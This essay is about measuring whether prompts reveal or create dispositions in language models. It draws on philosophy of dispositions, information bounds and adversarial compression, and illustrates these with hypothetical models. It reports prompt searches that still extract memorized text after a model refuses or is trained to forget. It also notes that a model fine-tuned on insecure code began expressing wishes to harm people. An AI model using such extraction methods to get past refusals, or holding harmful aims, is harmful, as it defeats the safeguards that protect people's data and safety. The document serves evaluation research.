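"Role play with large language models" compares a model's character to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. A chat model that has agreed to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the player asks for the object at the end and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. (A model that writes hidden notes could record an object and keep to it.) Similarly, a conversation may be consistent with many characters, and the next reply draws on one of them.

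Role-play accounts can also make the word "revealed" meaningless. According to *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024), all possible characters already exist in the model, and a prompt makes the model favor some of them. If so, every successful prompt, including the one that gets Clover to greet poets in an invented language, reveals something that was already there.

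Recent work raises the same doubt about standard psychological tests. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) analyzes dozens of models with questionnaires and behavioral tasks, and argues that the profiles largely reflect how researchers measure them. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that role, style and surrounding dialogue may strengthen, weaken or transform traits that the prompt states outright. A trait that a tester infers from one prompt is unlikely to be more stable than one the prompt states.

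It is also unclear what has the disposition. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread, not to the abstract model. After two hundred demonstrations, the entity in that conversation might be thoroughly rude, while other conversations on the same weights stay polite.

The argument is strong against long prompts, but it doesn't show that models have no dispositions. Shanahan and colleagues say that at any time only a tiny subset of the possible characters has a probability well above zero. Thistle and Clover may have the same repertoire of characters but give the rude ones very different probabilities after the same harmless remark. That difference lies in the weights, and it can count as a disposition even if the model has no true self. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing mainly about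 base models, before most of the evidence on how post-training favors one character was available.

Marks and colleagues describe a test in which the prompt contains no example of the behavior. A user's message offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stops just before the result. One task was among those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had most preferred in earlier tests, and the other was a harmful request. In one version, the model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped heads with tails, the model systematically favored the preferred task. Swapping the sides rules out a simple bias toward the word "heads". The base model usually stayed near 50%, so the preference probably came from post-training.

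*EigenBench* (2025) provides a rougher estimate. It combined five language models with five prompted personas, such as utilitarian and corporate, and scored the values of all 25 combinations. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the language model 21%. These shares depend on the choice of personas, and milder ones would probably have explained less. Still, the result suggests that the values a model expresses come partly from the prompt and partly from the model itself.

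### Finks, masks and suitable conditions

Philosophers met a similar problem in defining the dispositions of objects such as glasses and wires. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the simple account "Simple indeed – but false". On that account, something is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if it would respond that way when it met the stimulus, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the standard counterexamples, most of which have fairly close counterparts in language models.

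| Counterexample | Philosophers' case | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fink, which changes the disposition when the stimulus arrives | A device makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it | A long prompt turns the polite character in a conversation into a rude one |
| Mask, which blocks the response | Packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking | A filter blocks a rude model's insults |
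| Mimicker, which produces the response in something without the disposition | A man who hates styrofoam hears someone strike a dish and tears it apart | A prompt dictates an insult and asks the model to repeat it |
| Achilles' heel, a single weak spot | A sturdy concrete block shatters if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle | Nettle turns rude at one obsolete word |

The skeptic can call Clover's demonstrations a fink or a mimicker, depending on what is supposed to have the disposition. If it is the entity in the conversation, the demonstrations are a fink, because they changed that entity. If it is the model, they are a mimicker, because they made the model look rude without changing its weights.

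In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) develop an idea from a 2007 paper and abandon the search for one decisive condition. They propose that an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the specific cases in which the stimulus occurs. The concrete block breaks in one kind of fall and survives the rest, so it isn't fragile. The account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a yes-or-no condition can't explain.

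Elicitation cost depends on the easiest case, while the strength of a disposition, on this account, depends on how common the successful cases are. For example, a single obsolete word, one token long, triggers Nettle's behavior, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, only about one in 10,000 random ten-token prompts contains that word.

In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter points out a difficulty with objects that respond only by chance. A plate that has a 99% chance of breaking each time someone drops it is surely fragile. But it would not break in every possible continuation of any one fall, so strictly speaking "it would break" is never true of it. Vetter proposes counting every complete course of events as a separate case.

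A sampled language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of insulting the poet after each of a hundred remarks, and another always does so after thirty of them and never after the other seventy. If a remark counts only when an insult is more likely than not, the first model scores 0 and the second 30. If each possible reply counts as a case, weighted by its probability, both score 30%. A tester can compute this figure by averaging the probability of an insult over the remarks, but the average doesn't show whether a model is unpredictable or reliably gives insults on certain subjects.

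Vetter also complains that nobody has said what the proportion has to be suitable for. A fragile thing might break in 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in fewer than 1% of all situations, since it spends most of its time in a cupboard. Likewise, if 1% of conversations contain a critical remark and a model is rude after 40% of those remarks, it is rude in about 0.4% of conversations, assuming it is never rude otherwise. Vetter suggests dropping the stimulus from the definition, so that being disposed to break is closer to being able to break, in a large enough share of cases of any kind. Because almost every model can insult a poet, applying this definition to language models risks bringing back the skeptic's problem.

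The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the objection that there are infinitely many cases and no obvious way to compare their proportions. A context window allows only finitely many prompts, so the number of cases isn't infinite here, but we still have to choose how to weight them. Weighting every string of tokens equally would make the measure depend almost entirely on gibberish. If we instead weight prompts by how often people send them, we measure how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, which changes with the users.

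One workable rule is to exclude prompts that would work equally well if another behavior were substituted for the one being tested. If the insults in Clover's two hundred exchanges were replaced with remarks about the weather, Clover might well remark on the weather, so the rule excludes that prompt. It also excludes an order to insult the poet for the same reason. Thistle's prompt, a complaint that the last answer was a little long, contains no insult to replace, so it stays in. The rule is harder to apply when a user swears at the model, because swearing is an example of rudeness but also a provocation, and we would normally use provocation to find out whether someone is irritable.

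Safety training raises a further difficulty because its effects, unlike a filter, are part of the model. Suppose post-training left Clover's rude characters intact and added something that suppresses them. Choi holds that an object is not fragile if its own nature would make it lose its brittle structure when struck, so on his view Clover might have no disposition to be rude. Several other philosophers disagree, and they might say that Clover has the disposition but training masks it. Measurements alone won't settle which view is right, but a tester can report the behavior with and without the suppression.

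### The information test and adversarial compression

For exact texts, one test doesn't depend on choosing suitable conditions. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 16.6 bits, so twenty tokens can carry at most 332. If a twenty-token prompt reliably makes Clover produce a text whose surprisal without the prompt is 2,000 bits, the prompt can account for at most 332 of those bits, and at least 1,668 came from the model.

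By the counting bound, prompts of twenty tokens can yield at most 2³³² texts under greedy decoding. If a text is drawn at random from 2²⁰⁰⁰ equally likely ones, the chance that any of these prompts would yield it is at most 2⁻¹⁶⁶⁸. So if one does, the weights must in some way favor that text. With random sampling, the bits supplied by chance are added to the prompt's bits. A text that appears in one reply out of 1,024 adds ten bits to the prompt's 332, for a total of 342.

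The test works in only one direction. A prompt of two hundred tokens could carry 3,320 bits, more than enough to spell out the text, but it may have carried almost nothing relevant. The test is also nearly useless for traits. Without any help, an insult of some kind from Clover has a surprisal of only about 10 bits, less than a single token can carry. Testing many poems doesn't help. Two hundred insults in a row would have a surprisal of almost 2,000 bits, and a ten-token instruction might be enough to get them. Clover would have supplied most of those bits, but by knowing what an insult is and how to follow an instruction, not by being rude.

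Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use a simpler version of the test to find memorized text. Their adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

ACR = (tokens in the text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that yields it exactly),

under greedy decoding. They treat a text from the training data as memorized if the ratio is above 1. A definition that accepted any successful prompt would count every text that a model can repeat on request. One that required the model to complete a passage from its opening words would miss texts that a company had merely told its model to withhold.

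They estimated the ratio with an automated search that tries shorter prompts after each success and longer ones after each failure. They tested four kinds of text on Pythia models, whose training data is public. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, almost half of a set of famous quotations counted as memorized, as did some Wikipedia sentences, mainly ones that appear in many places online. No sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training counted as memorized, and no random strings did either. Larger models had memorized more of the quotations.

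The random strings are a weak control. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself. A sample of one hundred would almost certainly contain no such string, whatever the model had memorized. The news sentences are more informative because they resemble the training text and the search still found no short prompts for them.

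Even so, a ratio above 1 doesn't prove memorization. Suppose an unseen sentence has thirty tokens and 90 bits of surprisal. Six tokens from Pythia's vocabulary can carry almost 94 bits, so the counting argument doesn't rule out a six-token prompt and a ratio of 5. The search never came close to this on the news sentences, but a better search might. A request to count from 1 to 1,000 also has a huge ratio, although the model works out the list as it goes. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat such cases as beyond their scope. Surprisal handles them better because every number after the first few is nearly certain.

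Their most useful experiments test whether a model that has stopped producing a text still has it memorized. When they told a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations, it declined to give one, but the search then elicited the same quotation with nearly as few added tokens as before. They also trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps it could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but a considerable share still had a ratio above 1. A published method for making Llama 2 forget Harry Potter also left nearly as much of the tested text memorized as before.

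All these ratios depend on the search, which may have missed a shorter prompt for a text that appears safe. Replacing the search with a cruder one gave slightly longer prompts but the same pattern across the four kinds of text. Most of the results come from Pythia models. Nobody has labels showing which texts a model has memorized.

### Control behaviors, spread and persistence

Traits need comparisons instead. As with prompt searches, the most direct comparison is with a control behavior that is about as improbable without a prompt and takes about as many words. The tester demonstrates both behaviors with the same number of examples, in the same length and format. If Clover takes up remarks about the weather as quickly as insults, the demonstrations probably work by imitation. If it takes up insults after ten examples and the remarks only after two hundred, something in the model favors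 insults.

Post-training can distort this comparison, because it discourages insults but has little effect on talk about the weather. Equal counts might then mean that Clover has a disposition towards rudeness just strong enough to offset the training. Testing both behaviors on the base model would help separate these effects. A poor control can also suggest a disposition that isn't there. An invented language is hard to learn because its words are unfamiliar, so if a model learns insults faster than the language, that is only weak evidence of a disposition towards rudeness.

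Another test is whether the behavior spreads to topics the prompt never showed. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, diverse demonstrations often affected responses on a topic they had left out, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that was fine-tuned to write insecure code in reply to simple requests and also began to express wishes to harm people. Their explanation is that training favors the sort of character who would write such code. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the harmful wishes did not appear, presumably because writing it no longer implied malice.

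These results come from training, but something similar may hold for prompts. If Clover's two hundred exchanges opened with a note that every poet had asked for a comic roast, the insults might stop spreading to painters and cooks. A tester could run the prompt with and without the note. If the insults spread more without it, that would suggest Clover was picking up a character and not just a format.

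Spread shows that a model groups behaviors together, but not that it was already inclined towards them. Any model trained on human writing has probably learned that people who insult poets tend to insult painters. A lack of spread doesn't rule out a trait either, because traits can be narrow, as when an otherwise kind person is vicious about poetry. Looking inside the model may not settle the question, since Marks and colleagues cite evidence that a model uses the same internal representations for a trait whether training or a prompt produced it.

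The tester can also change the subject and see whether the behavior persists. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats personas as stable, recognizable profiles and hypothesizes that they occupy stable regions in a model's activation space. If a prompt moved Clover into such a region, the rudeness should last for some time after the poems stop. A copied pattern should fade once the conversation no longer resembles it.

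Real models seem to do some of each. Lu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B often took on a human role as soon as the prompt described one, but tended to acknowledge being a language model when asked directly. In one reply it said it was both a language model and an engineer. When they steered its activations away from the usual Assistant character, it could deny being a language model.

Persistence is hard to interpret because the demonstrations stay in the context after the subject changes, and each new insult adds another example. Polite replies about the new subject add examples of the opposite behavior. Deleting the demonstrations and everything after them would restore Clover's original behavior, since the weights never changed. Persistence is therefore always a property of a single conversation, and Chalmers locates the entity we talk to at that same level.

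### Two prompts for Clover

Suppose a tester finds a twenty-token prompt that makes Clover recite a savage satire on a poet. The satire has 400 tokens and an unprompted surprisal of 2,000 bits. The tester also has the two hundred demonstrations, which total 10,000 tokens and raise the rate of insults to 50%. In the table, the control for the satire is an unpublished satire of similar length and surprisal, and the control for the demonstrations is a remark about the weather that Clover makes as rarely as it insults.

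| Test | Twenty-token prompt for the satire | Two hundred demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Information | At most 332 bits in the prompt, 2,000 in the text | Up to 166,000 bits in the prompt, about 10 in the behavior |
| Control behavior | Shortest prompt found for the unpublished satire: 390 tokens | Weather remarks reach 50% after 190 demonstrations |
| Spread: insults to painters and cooks | 0.1%, the same as without the prompt | 45% (weather remarks spread to 8%) |
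| Persistence: insults to a new poet after ten exchanges about trains | 0.1% | 6% |

For the short prompt, the information test and the control both indicate that the satire was in Clover's weights, and its compression ratio is 20. Spread and persistence show no sign of rudeness. These results are all consistent with Clover having memorized a satire. A report headed "Clover attacks poets" could cite the first two rows as proof, but it would be wrong about the model's character.

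The tests conflict on the demonstrations. The information test gives no verdict. The control suggests imitation, because Clover needed about as many examples to make the weather remarks as to make the insults. The spread suggests a character, because the rudeness carried over to painters and cooks far more than the weather remarks did. But most of the rudeness disappeared after some conversation about trains.

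All four rows are consistent with Clover being a good mimic that has little inclination to be rude. On this reading, it has a general idea of a rude person and can act like one, but takes as long to do so as to learn an arbitrary habit, and soon stops. Alternatively, the ten polite exchanges about trains may have made it stop, by acting as ten examples of politeness. The tester could replace them with exchanges in which the assistant only reports departure times as bare numbers. If Clover then insulted the new poet 40% of the time, the 6% figure would reflect the effect of the polite replies more than how firmly Clover had adopted the character.

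### Capabilities, texts and traits

A capability is the easiest of these to establish. Nobody can convey the skill of multiplying large numbers in ten words, so if a ten-word prompt makes a model reliably solve new multiplication problems, the model already had the skill. It hardly matters how odd the prompt is, which fits Vetter's idea of a disposition as something an object can do. A long prompt needs more care because it might supply the skill, as a grammar and dictionary of a rare language might teach a model to translate it. When testers change the weights instead, they can use excess description length to address whether the training revealed the capability or supplied it.

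One successful extraction is enough to show that a model has memorized a text, provided that the prompt carries much less information than the text. The prompt can be strange, because the question is what the weights contain. That may be all a copyright holder needs to know, but someone whose phone number is in the training data may care more about whether an ordinary question brings it out. A phone number is also too short for the information test, because ten random digits have only about 33 bits, which is as much as two tokens can carry.

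A single success proves least about a character trait, because most capable models can play a rude character on request. Marks and colleagues suspect that the strange strings found by automated searches exploit flaws in the model and distort its portrayal of the Assistant, somewhat as getting an author drunk would distort a character in a novel. Such a string can still show that a text is in the weights, or that a determined user could get harmful help, but it is poor evidence of what the Assistant is like. To show that, the tester has to measure the share of fair provocations that produce the behavior, include a control, and defend the choice of which provocations are fair. Two testers who disagree about which provocations are fair could accept every number in Clover's table and still disagree about whether Clover is rude.
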